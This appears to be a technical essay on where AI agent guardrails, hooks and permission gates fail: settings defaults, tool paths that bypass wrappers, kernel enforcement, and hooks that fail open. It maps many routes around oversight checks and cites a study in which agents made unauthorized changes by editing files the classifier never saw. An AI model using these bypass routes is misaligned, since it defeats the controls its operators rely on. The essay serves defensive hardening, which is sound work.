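The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude Code's harness, loaded user, project and local settings files automatically when it was called the Claude Code SDK. Version 0.1.0 loaded only those the developer listed in the `settingSources` option. Anthropic made the change so that applications would behave the same way on every machine and one customer's settings wouldn't leak into another's session.

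Applications that relied on the old default stopped running any hooks in those files and stopped applying the permission rules there. Anthropic stated at the time that an agent wouldn't discover project-level hooks without the option. A lost allow rule soon shows up as refused calls, but a lost deny rule or hook is easy to miss, particularly in an application that approves its tools in code. The migration guide listed the change under "Breaking changes", but its TypeScript steps ended with "That's it! No other code changes are required," and a developer in a hurry could have stopped there.

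Anthropic has since restored the old default. Its current guide describes the change as brief and requires no action from users. But the earlier edition still described the empty default while telling users to install version 0.2.0, so either the change lasted well past 0.1.0 or the documentation was out of date. A March 24, 2026 GitHub commit adds all three sources to a copy of the coding application t3code so that its Claude sessions load project settings, which suggests that developers were still working around the empty default then.

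Now that the default is to load all settings again, an application that relied on isolation can pick up an allow rule from a local file, and that rule can bypass the approval function. Developers can pass an empty list to prevent this, but versions of the Python toolkit up to 0.1.59 treated an empty list as if the option were missing. That made no difference while the default was to load nothing, but under the restored default an empty list would load all settings.

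The safest course is to list the settings sources explicitly, in a toolkit version that applies the list, so that a new default has no effect. Hooks that the developer passes in code don't depend on settings files, and Anthropic says the toolkit reads managed policy settings regardless of the option's value.

OpenAI has a similar gap, which appears when a team switches products rather than versions. Codex has an Auto-review feature that reviews the agent's actions, but applications built on the Agents SDK or OpenAI's Responses API don't inherit it. A team that gets a task working in Codex and then rebuilds it as its own application has to add its own review, and the task will still run normally if the team forgets.

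An upgrade can change an agent's tools without changing the check. Claude Code's Monitor tool can start shell commands, but hooks with a `Bash` matcher have covered those commands only since version 2.1.314. A `PostToolUse` hook with that matcher still doesn't run for Monitor, so a team that uses one to log shell commands will miss those that Monitor starts. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic changed how its gateway combines layered policies, so that developers now receive the MCP servers from every policy that matches them. The upgrade alone can therefore give an agent new tools that aren't named in any existing matcher.

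The same release narrowed ask rules. Mods are plugins whose JavaScript functions run inside Claude Code. When a mod calls a tool directly, the call no longer triggers a permission prompt, even if the user has written an ask rule for that tool. Deny rules and organization policy still apply. If the shop had an ask rule on a payments tool, the harness would still prompt when the model requested a refund, but a mod could call the same tool without a prompt. In auto mode, mods that the model writes now also turn on without a prompt.

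## Code paths that no wrapper covers

A developer can fix most scope gaps by correcting a setting, because the action still passes through a point where the harness could check it. On an uncovered path, the action takes effect without passing through the check's enforcement point, so no matcher or rule written for that check applies to it. The developer has to add another check, move the existing one or block the path.

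### How ordinary changes open new paths

The refund shop has had an uncovered path from the start. It uses a payments server to look up charges, but the server also includes a refund tool. That tool can send money without approval because the approval step applies only to `issue_refund`.

Other uncovered paths can appear as the shop improves its system. For example, a developer might write a tool called `close_complaint`, which marks a complaint as resolved and refunds the delivery charge through a helper function that calls the payment provider directly. The harness receives only a request to close a complaint, so the approval step doesn't check the refund, even if it is $150.

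The shop then puts a gateway in front of the payments server and writes the $100 rule there as well. The gateway is sometimes slow, so a developer adds a fallback client that connects directly to the server after ten seconds. Customers wait less, but refunds sent through the fallback bypass the rule.

Finally, the shop adds `start_recall`, which launches a background job that refunds everyone who bought a faulty product. The harness can check only the call itself, which contains a product code but no amounts, because the job pays the refunds after the call returns.

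None of these changes causes an error. The original approval step also keeps passing its tests, because it still works on every call that reaches it.

### Tools outside the guardrail pipeline

Vendors document some of the uncovered paths in their products. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, tool guardrails cover function tools, which developers write as ordinary functions. OpenAI states that the guardrails don't cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. This is hard to avoid for hosted tools, because they run on OpenAI's servers, where the developer's harness can't block a call before it takes effect. Omitting the built-in tools is more surprising, since a shell command can do far more damage than most functions.

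OpenAI's tool guardrails can now cover tools from local MCP servers if the developer configures them, but not hosted MCP tools, according to Arcjet, a security company that compares its own product with OpenAI's. The shop could connect its payments server either way and the refunds agent would work equally well, but only the local connection would allow a guardrail on refund amounts.

Handoffs are also outside the pipeline, even though the model requests them the same way it requests tools. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent named Refund Agent appears to the model as a tool called `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The developer can have the model attach a short note, such as a reason and a priority, and can write a callback that stores the note. If the model copies a card number into the reason, no tool guardrail removes the number before the callback saves the note. The SDK can check that the note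 has the right fields, but that check doesn't look for card numbers.

OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions, so the SDK can pause some calls that its tool guardrails can't inspect. A developer who uses both approval and guardrails needs a separate list of the tools each one covers.

According to the May 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Hooks*, the Codex hook that runs before a tool call could intercept patches, MCP calls and simple shell commands. It didn't intercept web searches, and it caught only some of the commands that went through a newer shell mechanism. OpenAI called the hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because Codex can often do equivalent work with another tool. A team that wrote its hook for the older shell mechanism could have lost coverage if Codex began using the newer one, even if the hook itself hadn't changed.

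GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a firewall that limits its internet access. GitHub says that the firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, so it doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the agent's environment. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub posts a warning on the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. An MCP server could contact an unapproved address without triggering a warning, so a reviewer who sees no warnings could wrongly conclude that nothing contacted one.

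### Checks on model calls and checks on tool calls

Amazon Bedrock's guardrails filter only the text going to and from a model. An agent's tool calls happen between model calls, and according to AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, nothing validates a tool's arguments between the model's decision and the tool's execution. An administrator can make the guardrails mandatory for every model call in an AWS account, but all of the account's tool calls could still be uncovered.

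AWS adds three checkpoints using hooks in Strands, its toolkit for building agents. The first checks the incoming message before the model runs. The second checks a tool's arguments and can cancel the call. The third checks the tool's result and can replace it with an error. In the shop, the second checkpoint could keep a customer's personal details out of a request to an outside server, and the third could stop offensive text in a policy document from reaching the refunds agent.

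The sample code leaves some gaps, which matter more than they would in a private project because developers often copy sample code. The second checkpoint sends an argument to the guardrail only if it is a plain string, so it skips numbers, lists and nested objects. If the shop's refund tool took the customer's name and address as a single object, the checkpoint would run on every refund without examining either. The code can also limit a hook to named tools, and AWS shows one hook for web search and another for customer records. A third tool added later would have no check on its arguments or results until someone added its name to a hook.

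### Other routes to the same effect

An agent can take an uncovered path without intending to evade a check. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as canceling old jobs or deleting stale files. Auto mode's classifier checked shell commands and calls to outside services, but auto mode allowed file edits inside the project folder without classifying them. Anthropic exempted these edits because developers can review them through version control.

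The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 (36.8%) were file edits that never reached the classifier, and 51 of the 93 affected something the user hadn't authorized. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, which had the same effect in the test environment.

The percentage probably doesn't apply to ordinary projects. Ji and colleagues put the state files inside the project folder and treated an edit to one as a real deletion or cancellation, but most job schedulers don't work that way. The problem is more realistic for projects whose files control live systems, such as deployment settings that take effect when someone saves them. Better coverage would also have fixed less than half of the failures, because the classifier had reviewed 64 of the 115 unauthorized actions that auto mode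 let through.

*Metis* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions as they run, concludes from this kind of result that a permission gate should report which ways of causing an effect it covers. A list of covered tools isn't enough if two tools can change the same thing.

Scripts create a similar problem. If a rule forbids committing code before the tests pass, a check on tool calls can find the commit command in a shell request, but it will probably miss a commit made inside a release script that the agent runs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that enforces such rules in the operating system's kernel, which handles every file operation, process start and network connection.

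One test compared ActPlane with three kinds of check on tool calls: a language model, pattern matching and a system that tracks the flow of data. The test had 114 violations, three for each of 38 rules. Some were direct tool calls, and others happened inside scripts or behind commands that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while the three checks detected 34–40%. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations.

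The size of the gap depends on the mix of violations Zheng and colleagues chose. If each rule had one direct violation and two indirect ones, as the design suggests, a check that caught every direct violation and nothing else would score 33%. The gap would be smaller in a project whose agent seldom runs scripts.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to map this problem more generally. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's output can lead to an effect. Six involve tool servers. In three of these, the harness reaches a server over HTTP, through a pipe to a local program or through another local channel. In the other three, one tool calls a server on behalf of another tool, the harness makes a request that isn't a tool call (such as reading a document from the server), or the server sends a request back to the harness.

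Another five paths run on the agent's own machine. A tool can work purely in memory, operate directly on files, start a subprocess, leave a background process running or hand a job to a scheduler. Two paths lead to the network, one directly and one through another local program such as a database. In the last two, the agent delegates to another agent, or the harness acts on the model's output without any tool call, as when a coding program copies code from a model's reply into a file.

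Toyoda and colleagues then considered eight placements for a control, including one with no control, and worked out what should happen on each path. The possible outcomes are checked, prevented by something outside the policy, and bypassed. Some outcomes depend on how the developer connects the parts. For example, a control covers a subagent only if the subagent uses the same tool dispatcher or inherits the same settings. The table counts these derived outcomes.

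| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Same gateway, direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Same again, local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
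| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A plain gateway is certain to check only one path, HTTP calls to tool servers. Yet gateways are the largest group among the products Toyoda and colleagues classified. A control placed in the kernel could check 13 paths. It misses tools that work purely in memory, because they make no requests to the operating system. Its coverage of scheduled jobs depends on which events it monitors.

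Five code paths bypass a wrapper placed anywhere except the kernel: direct file operations, connections through a local program, scheduled jobs, background processes and requests from a tool server back to the harness. The shop's recall job is a background process, so neither harness permissions nor a gateway would check its refunds.

Two of these judgments are open to question. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file tools as an example of direct file operations, but Claude Code's permission rules do inspect calls to those tools. Their judgment better suits a tool whose arguments don't reveal which files it will change. The row for harness permissions with a gateway also lists two paths as bypassed, although coverage of those paths depends on setup when the gateway is used alone. Adding harness permissions shouldn't remove the gateway's coverage, so the combination may do slightly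 better than the table suggests.

### What the test runs found

Toyoda and colleagues then tested the placements with real software. They replayed 15 scripted actions without a language model, so that every run contained the same actions. After confirming that the control could refuse a forbidden action, they compared its log with the record from a separate kernel sensor, which captured what actually happened. The main harness was an open one called Pi. They used part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for the gateway and ActPlane for the kernel.

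With harness permissions and a gateway together, the controls checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions (direct network connections, process launches, file writes and attempts to read credentials) took effect unchecked. The gateway without harness permissions checked the same seven tool calls when all tool servers were behind it and direct network access was blocked. The block also prevented two network actions, which left six actions unchecked.

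The kernel result was further from its theoretical limit. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, including a process launch that it stopped. The other eight bypassed it. They were all seven tool calls, which produced events that the tested version didn't monitor, and a network message of a type that ActPlane doesn't cover. A kernel control can check an event only if its developers have written a hook for it, so the 13 paths in the table are the most it could check.

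The harness and gateway together missed the eight actions that weren't tool calls. ActPlane checked seven of those but missed others that the harness and gateway covered. Running all three should therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't test this. They do recommend pairing harness enforcement with kernel monitoring.

A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts with the gateway, and most placements gave the same counts on two types of processor. But the scripted actions used only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through a local pipe, direct operations by the harness and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 paths, including background processes and every entry that depends on setup, come from analysis alone. The list of paths may also be incomplete, because Toyoda and colleagues drew it up by studying real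 harnesses and comparing proposals with two AI models, a sensible method that can't rule out a sixteenth path.

Even when a harmful action is checked, the policy at the enforcement point could still allow it. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier checked 91 unauthorized actions and allowed 64 of them. A control can stop only the harmful actions it checks, and how many of those it stops depends on the quality of its decisions.

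### Seeing more actions but less of their meaning

A control placed in the kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about each action. A gateway can read the contents of a tool request, and harness permissions can use the tool's name, its arguments and the session. A kernel control typically gets a file name or connection address and the process responsible, and it also has to handle events from programs unrelated to the agent.

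In the shop, the kernel would record an encrypted connection to the payment provider. The record would look much the same for a $50 refund and a $250 refund, so a kernel control couldn't enforce the $100 rule. The approval step receives the amount, but only for calls to `issue_refund`.

Zheng and colleagues collected instruction files for coding agents from 64 software projects and identified 1,127 rules about actions or files that a system could observe. Only 26% of these rules stated everything needed to enforce them. For example, "run the full test suite before committing" doesn't name the command that runs the tests, so a kernel control can't apply the rule until someone supplies it. ActPlane has an agent read the project and write the exact rule. This makes the kernel check more useful, but the agent can write a rule that is too narrow and misses violations, or one that is too broad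 and stops legitimate work.

Low-level controls also have practical drawbacks. Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. It slowed work only slightly in Zheng and colleagues' tests, by 1.9% for a replay of an agent's work and by at most 8.4% for a build of the Linux kernel.

Another approach gives the person or model approving a command more information about its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, which runs a command in a sandbox and reports what changed. In one case, a user asked for a database migration, and the command for it also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it because it was exactly the command the user had requested. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked it. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record of events,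 so an approver could read it quickly. This approach suits commands that change local files, but a refund is harder to try in a sandbox unless the payment provider offers a test mode.

A low-level control can sometimes work without interpreting an action, by blocking a path and leaving the rest to a check that has more information. The shop could block all connections to the payment provider except those from one approved program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. That maintenance is useful here because a new tool that needs the network won't work until someone configures its access, whereas a new tool on an unchecked path works immediately.

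### Counting coverage in the refund shop

To measure coverage by hand, the shop's developer can list every way the system sends money and mark which checks each one goes through. The list should start from outgoing payments, because a list of the agent's tools would omit the fallback client and wouldn't show that `close_complaint` issues refunds. The monthly figures below are invented.

| Route to a refund | Approval on `issue_refund` | Rule in the gateway | Refunds in a normal month |
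|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | Yes | No | 900 |
| Payments server through the gateway | No | Yes | 60 |
| Payments server through the fallback client | No | No | 4 |
| Helper in `close_complaint` | No | No | 36 |
| Recall job | No | No | 0 |

The approval step covers 20% of the routes but 90% of the 1,000 refunds. Adding the gateway raises these figures to 40% and 96%. A manager who saw only the 96% might reasonably decide that the rest could wait. If the shop then recalled a toaster and the job paid another 1,000 refunds, the two checks would cover 960 of 2,000 refunds, or 48%, without any change to the settings. The shop needs both measures because coverage by volume describes past traffic, while coverage by route shows what could happen next.

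A stricter check when the harness dispatches tools would close some of the gaps. *Cordon* (2026) describes one that rejects, or records as a violation, any call that comes from an unsupported tool or lacks a description of its effects. It also ties retries to the original task, so a repeated action doesn't look like a new and unrelated one. If set to reject such calls, this check would have blocked the payments server's refund tool until a developer had described it. It would help less with `close_complaint`, because the harness dispatches that call as a complaint and the helper sends the money afterward.

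All five routes end at the payment provider, so enforcing the $100 rule just before it would give the most complete coverage. The shop could give the provider's key only to one small payment service and have that service refuse any refund above $100 without a recorded approval for the same order and amount. The tools, the fallback client and the recall job would then all have to go through it. The service would receive the refund amount but not the conversation, so the abuse check would have to stay where it is.

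This works only if no other program still has a key that can send money. The old helper may have one in its settings, and an outside company that runs the payments server may have another. The shop should replace the old keys and limit the server's new key to looking up charges. If the developer has overlooked a route, refunds sent through it will fail, and someone will probably report the problem.

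## When the check itself breaks: failing open and failing closed

The payment service proposed for the refund shop refuses any refund above $100 unless it finds a recorded approval. Suppose the approval database is down when a $250 refund arrives. The service can pay anyway, which is failing open, or refuse, which is failing closed. The developer of any check faces this choice, because any program can crash, hang, fail to start or print something unreadable. Many developers get whatever the harness does by default. Such mistakes are common enough that OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, has a category for mishandled errors.

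### Exit codes in Claude Code hooks

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and any other number, most often 1, means failure. Claude Code uses a different convention for hooks that run before a tool call. Exit code 2 blocks the call, and 0 means the hook ran normally. Anthropic calls any other code, including 1, a non-blocking error. In that case, the harness shows a notice in the transcript, and the call continues to the ordinary permission steps.

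If a developer follows the usual convention and has the hook refuse commands with exit code 1, the hook does not block any of the violations it detects. A Python script that crashes also exits with 1, so the call continues. The call also continues if the settings file has a mistyped path to the script, because the shell returns a code such as 127.

A hook can also print its decision in JSON, a structured text format. The outcome then depends on both the printed output and the exit code:

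| Printed output | Exit code 0 | Exit code 2 | Any other exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Printed decision applies | Call blocked | Printed decision applies |
| JSON that is broken or has invalid fields | Error notice, call continues | Call blocked | Error notice, call continues |
| Plain text or nothing | No decision, call continues | Call blocked | Error notice, call continues |

If a hook prints valid JSON that approves a call and then crashes with exit code 1, the approval still applies. A failure is harder to notice when the hook prints plain text and exits with code 0, because no error notice appears. The harness reads a decision only if the output is a single JSON object and nothing else. If a shell startup file prints a greeting before the hook's denial, the harness treats all of the output as plain text, and the forbidden call goes ahead.

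A hook that hangs also fails open. By default, the harness waits 600 seconds for a command hook, then cancels it, discards its output and continues with the call. In Claude Code, however, a hook that times out during a model change blocks the change. A shorter timeout reduces waiting, but more calls go unchecked when the hook is slow.

Hooks that send the call to a web server fail open when the connection fails or the server returns an error. Suppose the shop's policy server requires an access token, which the hook reads from an environment variable. If the developer forgets to add that variable to the list the hook may use, the harness sends an empty value. The server would presumably reject the request, and the tool call would continue.

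A call that gets past a broken hook doesn't always run, because deny rules still apply and, in Manual mode, the harness asks the user before most shell commands. But a developer who trusts the hook to catch bad commands has good reason to add an allow rule for the tool, to avoid being asked about the rest. If the hook then breaks, any command that no deny rule blocks will run without the user being asked.

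### Blocking the call when a hook fails

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic added a setting called `onFailure` for command and HTTP hooks, in version 2.1.295 of Claude Code. If a developer sets it to `"block"`, the harness blocks the call when any of these happens:

- the hook can't start, for example because the script is missing;
- the hook times out;
- a command hook returns an exit code other than 0 or 2, even if it printed an approval;
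- an HTTP hook can't connect, or the server returns a status outside the 200s;
- the hook returns JSON that the harness can't parse or that has invalid fields.

Before this, a developer could make a script exit with code 2 on every error, but that didn't help if the script was missing. The new setting covers that case, and developers can confirm this by leaving the script out.

The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background, since the action doesn't wait for them, or on four events that fire when an agent, subagent or teammate is about to stop or a task is about to be marked complete. Blocking one of those events sends the agent back to work, but Anthropic points out that the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. Hooks that call an MCP tool don't have the setting, so they still fail open if the tool returns an error or its server isn't connected.

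`onFailure` doesn't treat plain text with exit code 0 as a failure, so the greeting in the earlier example would still let the forbidden call through. Exit code 2 is safer for a simple refusal because it blocks the call no matter what the hook prints.

Anthropic's deletion hook could fail in a similar way. It uses a program called jq to extract the shell command from the harness's message. On a machine without jq, the script gets an empty string, finds no forced deletion in it and exits with 0. Anthropic tells readers to install jq first, but `onFailure` wouldn't protect anyone who forgot. Adding `set -e` near the top of the script would make it stop at the first failed command, with an exit code that `onFailure` can catch.

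Another exception is that the harness ignores exit code 2 from hooks that run when a call needs permission, so these scripts have to print their denial in JSON. With `onFailure` set to `"block"`, a crash denies the request, but a deliberate exit code 2 still doesn't.

On Windows, the default depends on whether the computer has Git Bash, a Unix-style shell that comes with Git for Windows. Without it, a hook written as a shell command normally runs in PowerShell. If the hook then fails before a tool call or at a permission request, the harness can block the call even with `onFailure` unset. A developer could test the hook, see it block on failure, and later make it fail open by installing Git for Windows for an unrelated reason. Setting `onFailure` explicitly avoids this problem.

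### Callbacks in the Agent SDK

An application built on the Claude Agent SDK can pass its hooks as callbacks, which are functions in its own code. If a callback crashes before a tool call, the call continues and the application receives a warning. Anthropic states that if the callback times out, the harness blocks the call. Command hooks let the call continue in both cases, so moving a check from one form to the other can change what happens when it times out.

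Anthropic added `onFailure` for callbacks on November 3, 2026. With `"block"` set, a callback that returns nothing also counts as failing. A callback that catches its own error and returns an empty object isn't counted as failing, because an empty object means the callback has made no decision. Anthropic recommends catching errors in a callback that reports tool use to an outside service, since a failed report shouldn't interrupt the agent. If a developer copied that pattern into a guard, the guard would fail open even with `"block"` set.

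The SDK won't start a query if the installed version of Claude Code doesn't support the option. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar safeguard for hooks in settings files, so an older version on a laptop might ignore the setting.

### When auto mode gets no verdict

In many auto mode sessions, the model provider's server reviews tool calls, so Claude Code doesn't run its own classifier through separate requests. Anthropic says Claude Code denies an action if the server is reviewing the session but returns no verdict on that action. If the server doesn't review the session at all, perhaps because a gateway drops the review request, Claude Code can fall back to its own classifier.

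On November 6, 2026, Anthropic removed that fallback for sessions with telemetry or feature flags turned off, including those behind language model gateways. Claude Code now asks the user about calls the server can't check, or denies them. Sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Foundry keep the old behavior. Elsewhere, users can set an environment variable that makes Claude Code skip the server and always use its own classifier.

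Under the old behavior, the second classifier still reviewed the calls, so the system wasn't quite failing open. But a company that relied on the server's review could lose it without any calls being blocked. The new behavior makes the loss obvious but causes more interruptions. Three days earlier, Anthropic had also added a notice for when a subagent's call gets no response from the check. Previously, nothing in the main view showed that this had happened.

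### Guardrails and sandboxes that don't start

OpenAI's library of ready-made guardrails fails open by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a guardrail can't run, for example because its configuration contains an invalid model name, the library reports that the guardrail didn't trigger. The application gets the same result as for a harmless message. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors` to true makes the library raise an exception instead. (The example code uses GPT-5, so the default may have changed since.)

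OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the strict setting "Fail-Secure Mode". Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean nearly the opposite of OpenAI's "Fail-Safe Mode", so a developer who knew the older term could easily choose the wrong mode.

Sandboxes can fail open before the agent takes its first action. Anthropic says that if Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a program is missing or the platform is unsupported, commands run without it by default. On Linux, the sandbox needs two programs that the user has to install, bubblewrap and socat. An earlier edition of the documentation mentions a warning, but nobody may see it in an automated job. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. Bike4Mind's *Sandbox Troubleshooting* describes a similar default in another command-line tool, where commands run unsandboxed with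 a warning if the sandbox program is missing.

A more lenient startup rule can also disable a check indirectly. Since October 30, 2026, Claude Code cloud sessions started from the web, desktop and mobile apps have opened even when their setup script fails. This is convenient when the script only installs a code formatter, but if the script installs jq for the deletion hook and that installation fails, the session can start with a hook that allows every deletion.

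### What failing closed costs

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on a cluster of machines, supports both failing open and failing closed. Before it creates or changes anything in the cluster, it can send the request to separate services called admission webhooks. A validating webhook accepts or rejects the request, and a mutating webhook can change it. The `failurePolicy` field determines what happens if a webhook fails. `Fail`, the default, rejects the request, and `Ignore` lets it through.

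Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns that `Fail` can reject requests that comply with every policy while a webhook is down, and can also prevent the webhook from recovering. In one example, a webhook accepts new programs only if they have a certain label, but its own program lacks it. When the machine running the webhook breaks, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement elsewhere, and the webhook rejects the replacement. Two webhooks that check each other's programs can also block each other's recovery if both go down together.

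Open Policy Agent, a project for enforcing policies in software systems, describes a similar loop in its Kubernetes tool, Gatekeeper. The webhook can't run until someone adds a machine to the cluster, and Kubernetes can't add the machine until the webhook approves it. The emergency remedy is to delete the webhook's configuration, which turns off the check for everyone.

The training site iximiuz Labs describes an outage, first reported by the consultancy Jetstack, in which a failing webhook blocked the changes needed to restart it. Outshift by Cisco warns that a single failed webhook request can bring down a whole cluster if the webhook also covers the cluster's system components.

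Some projects choose `Ignore` for this reason. KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program run, defaults to it in version 2.13 so that an unavailable webhook doesn't block work, according to its *Admission Webhooks* documentation. Users who want validation every time have to select `Fail`.

Kubernetes recommends combining the two by letting mutating webhooks fail open and having a validating check examine the final request. If the mutating webhook is down, requests that already comply still get through, and the validating check can reject the rest. The shop could treat its faulty-goods rule this way. If the rule fails, a customer gets $50 instead of $250 until someone corrects it, and the approval step still fails closed. The redactor shouldn't fail open unless a later check stops text containing a card number from being written.

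A broken hook that blocks every shell command can also lock a coding agent out of the commands it might need to repair the hook, so a person has to step in. Short timeouts and a second copy of the policy server make this less likely. Kubernetes also advises starting a new mutating webhook with `Ignore` in a small test area. That makes sense for an agent's hooks too, as long as someone changes the setting before relying on them.

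People may switch off a check that blocks their work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, some developers avoid frequent approval requests by skipping permission checks. Those requests came from working checks, so this is only indirect evidence about broken ones, but a check that blocks harmless work is probably even more tempting to remove. Since Claude Code has no off switch for a single hook, one broken hook could lead a team to disable all of them.

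### The arithmetic of a broken check

Suppose a check runs 100,000 times a day and fails 0.1% of the time. If it fails open, 100 actions a day go unchecked, and if it fails closed, the harness blocks 100 a day, nearly all of them harmless. A 0.1% failure rate could also mean one outage of almost nine hours a year, during which the harness lets every action through unchecked or blocks every action.

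By the same figure, if people switch off a fail-closed check for more than about nine hours a year, it leaves more actions unchecked than a fail-open check would.

Blocks become more common when several checks cover the same action. If five fail-closed checks run in series and each is independently available 99.9% of the time, all five work with probability 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. The harness then blocks about 500 of the 100,000 actions instead of 100. A task with 50 tool calls needs 250 working checks, and 0.999²⁵⁰ is about 0.78, so a check failure would block at least one call in more than one task in five. Retrying each failed check once would reduce that to about one task in 4,000, but only if the failures are brief and independent, so it won't help much during an outage.

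To choose between failing open and failing closed, let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the loss if it goes through, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless action. Each time the check fails, failing open costs *p* × *H* on average, while failing closed costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Failing closed is cheaper when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

The check's failure rate scales the expected losses from failing open and failing closed equally, so a more reliable check reduces both without changing which is smaller.

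Suppose the shop's staff would refuse 5% of refunds above $100, a wrongful refund costs the shop $250, and delaying an honest one costs $2 in staff time. On average, failing open costs 0.05 × $250 = $12.50 per failure and failing closed costs 0.95 × $2 = $1.90, so the approval step should fail closed.

The abuse check, by contrast, could reasonably fail open. If one message in 1,000 is abusive, each one that gets through costs $20, and turning away an honest customer costs $2, then failing open costs an average of 2 cents per message and failing closed costs almost $2. This holds only if the shop gets an alert when the check breaks, because otherwise a brief failure could turn into months without a check.

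This calculation assumes that harmful actions are no more common when the check is broken. That may be wrong if the same input causes the harm and breaks the check, such as a shell command so convoluted that the check crashes. The calculation also assumes that every blocked action costs the same, although the tenth hour of an outage may cost the shop much more than the first. For an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a production database without a backup, *H* is so large that failing closed is better even if *p* is tiny.

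Sometimes the harness can ask a person instead of blocking the action, though someone then has to answer the prompt. This doesn't work overnight if nobody is there. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, to deny calls that would otherwise prompt a person, so the agent can continue with other work.

### Missing rules, unknown settings and absent policy files

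A check can also lack the information it needs to decide. The policy file may be missing, it may contain a misspelled setting, or it may have no rule for a new tool. This simplified Python code fails closed in all three cases:

```python
policy = load_policy("policy.json")    # stops if the file is missing
if set(policy) != {"tools", "timeout"}:
    raise SystemExit("Missing or unknown setting")

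def call_tool(name, args):
    check = policy["tools"].get(name)
    if check is None:
        return refuse("No rule for this tool")
    try:
        verdict = run_check(check, args, policy["timeout"])
    except Exception:
        return refuse("The check failed")
    if verdict != "allow":
        return refuse("The check did not allow this call")
    return run_tool(name, args)
```

The last condition matters most because it lets a tool run only if the check explicitly allows it. If the condition instead refused only when the verdict was `"deny"`, an empty or garbled verdict would let the call through.

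Refusing unregistered tools also covers tools that don't exist yet. If the owner of the shop's payments server later added one called `reverse_charge`, the agent couldn't use it until someone wrote a rule for it. In unattended runs, Claude Code's Manual mode likewise refuses calls that need approval and haven't received it. According to Anthropic, unattended runs that set no mode have started in Manual mode since version 2.1.302. Before that, some could start in auto mode.

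An allow rule can weaken this protection if it covers more than its author intended. Before October 14, 2026, an allow rule for an MCP server named `a` could also cover a server named `a__b`, so a new server might get permission because of its name. Anthropic then limited each rule to the server it names. A developer who allows every tool from a server still approves any tools the server's owner adds later.

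Unknown settings are harder to handle. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that until version 2.1.101, released on April 10, an unrecognized hook event name in a settings file made Claude Code ignore the entire file. One spelling mistake could disable every deny rule and hook in it. Claude Code now keeps the rest of the file, which is much better, but the misspelled hook presumably still doesn't run. If Claude Code refused to start instead, the user would have to notice the mistake.

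Anthropic has done this for one command, `claude remote-control`. The command used to accept a `--sandbox` flag that had no effect, so users could reasonably believe their sessions were sandboxed. Since October 14, it has exited with an error when given that flag.

Rejecting every unknown setting can block settings that are valid in a newer version. On October 8, Anthropic changed its gateway to start anyway, with a warning, when a policy for Claude Desktop contains a setting the gateway doesn't recognize, so that companies don't have to upgrade the gateway for each new setting. Six days later, it stopped the gateway from starting when a policy contains a setting that Claude Desktop can't use from a gateway. This is a sensible compromise, but a misspelled setting could look like a new one and trigger only a warning.

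Requiring a policy file at startup causes a similar problem if the file comes from a server, because nobody can start work when that server is down. Claude Desktop now shows a notice when an organization's remote settings haven't loaded for a coding session, which helps someone looking at the screen but doesn't enforce the missing rules. A company could instead keep a signed copy of the last policy on each machine and let sessions start from it for a limited time, such as a day. A short outage wouldn't stop work, and a machine without a valid copy wouldn't start an agent.

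## Misconfiguration as a cause of breaches in ordinary software

Security writers often call misconfiguration a leading cause of data breaches. That claim combines three others. There is good evidence that many systems contain a misconfiguration, weak evidence that breaches often begin with one, and mostly indirect evidence that a misconfiguration often makes a breach worse.

### How common misconfigurations are

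Every few years, OWASP ranks ten categories of risk in web applications. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks security misconfiguration second, up from fifth in 2021. The data cover more than 2.8 million applications and come mostly from companies that test software. For each type of weakness, OWASP asked contributors how many applications they had tested and how many had the weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four.

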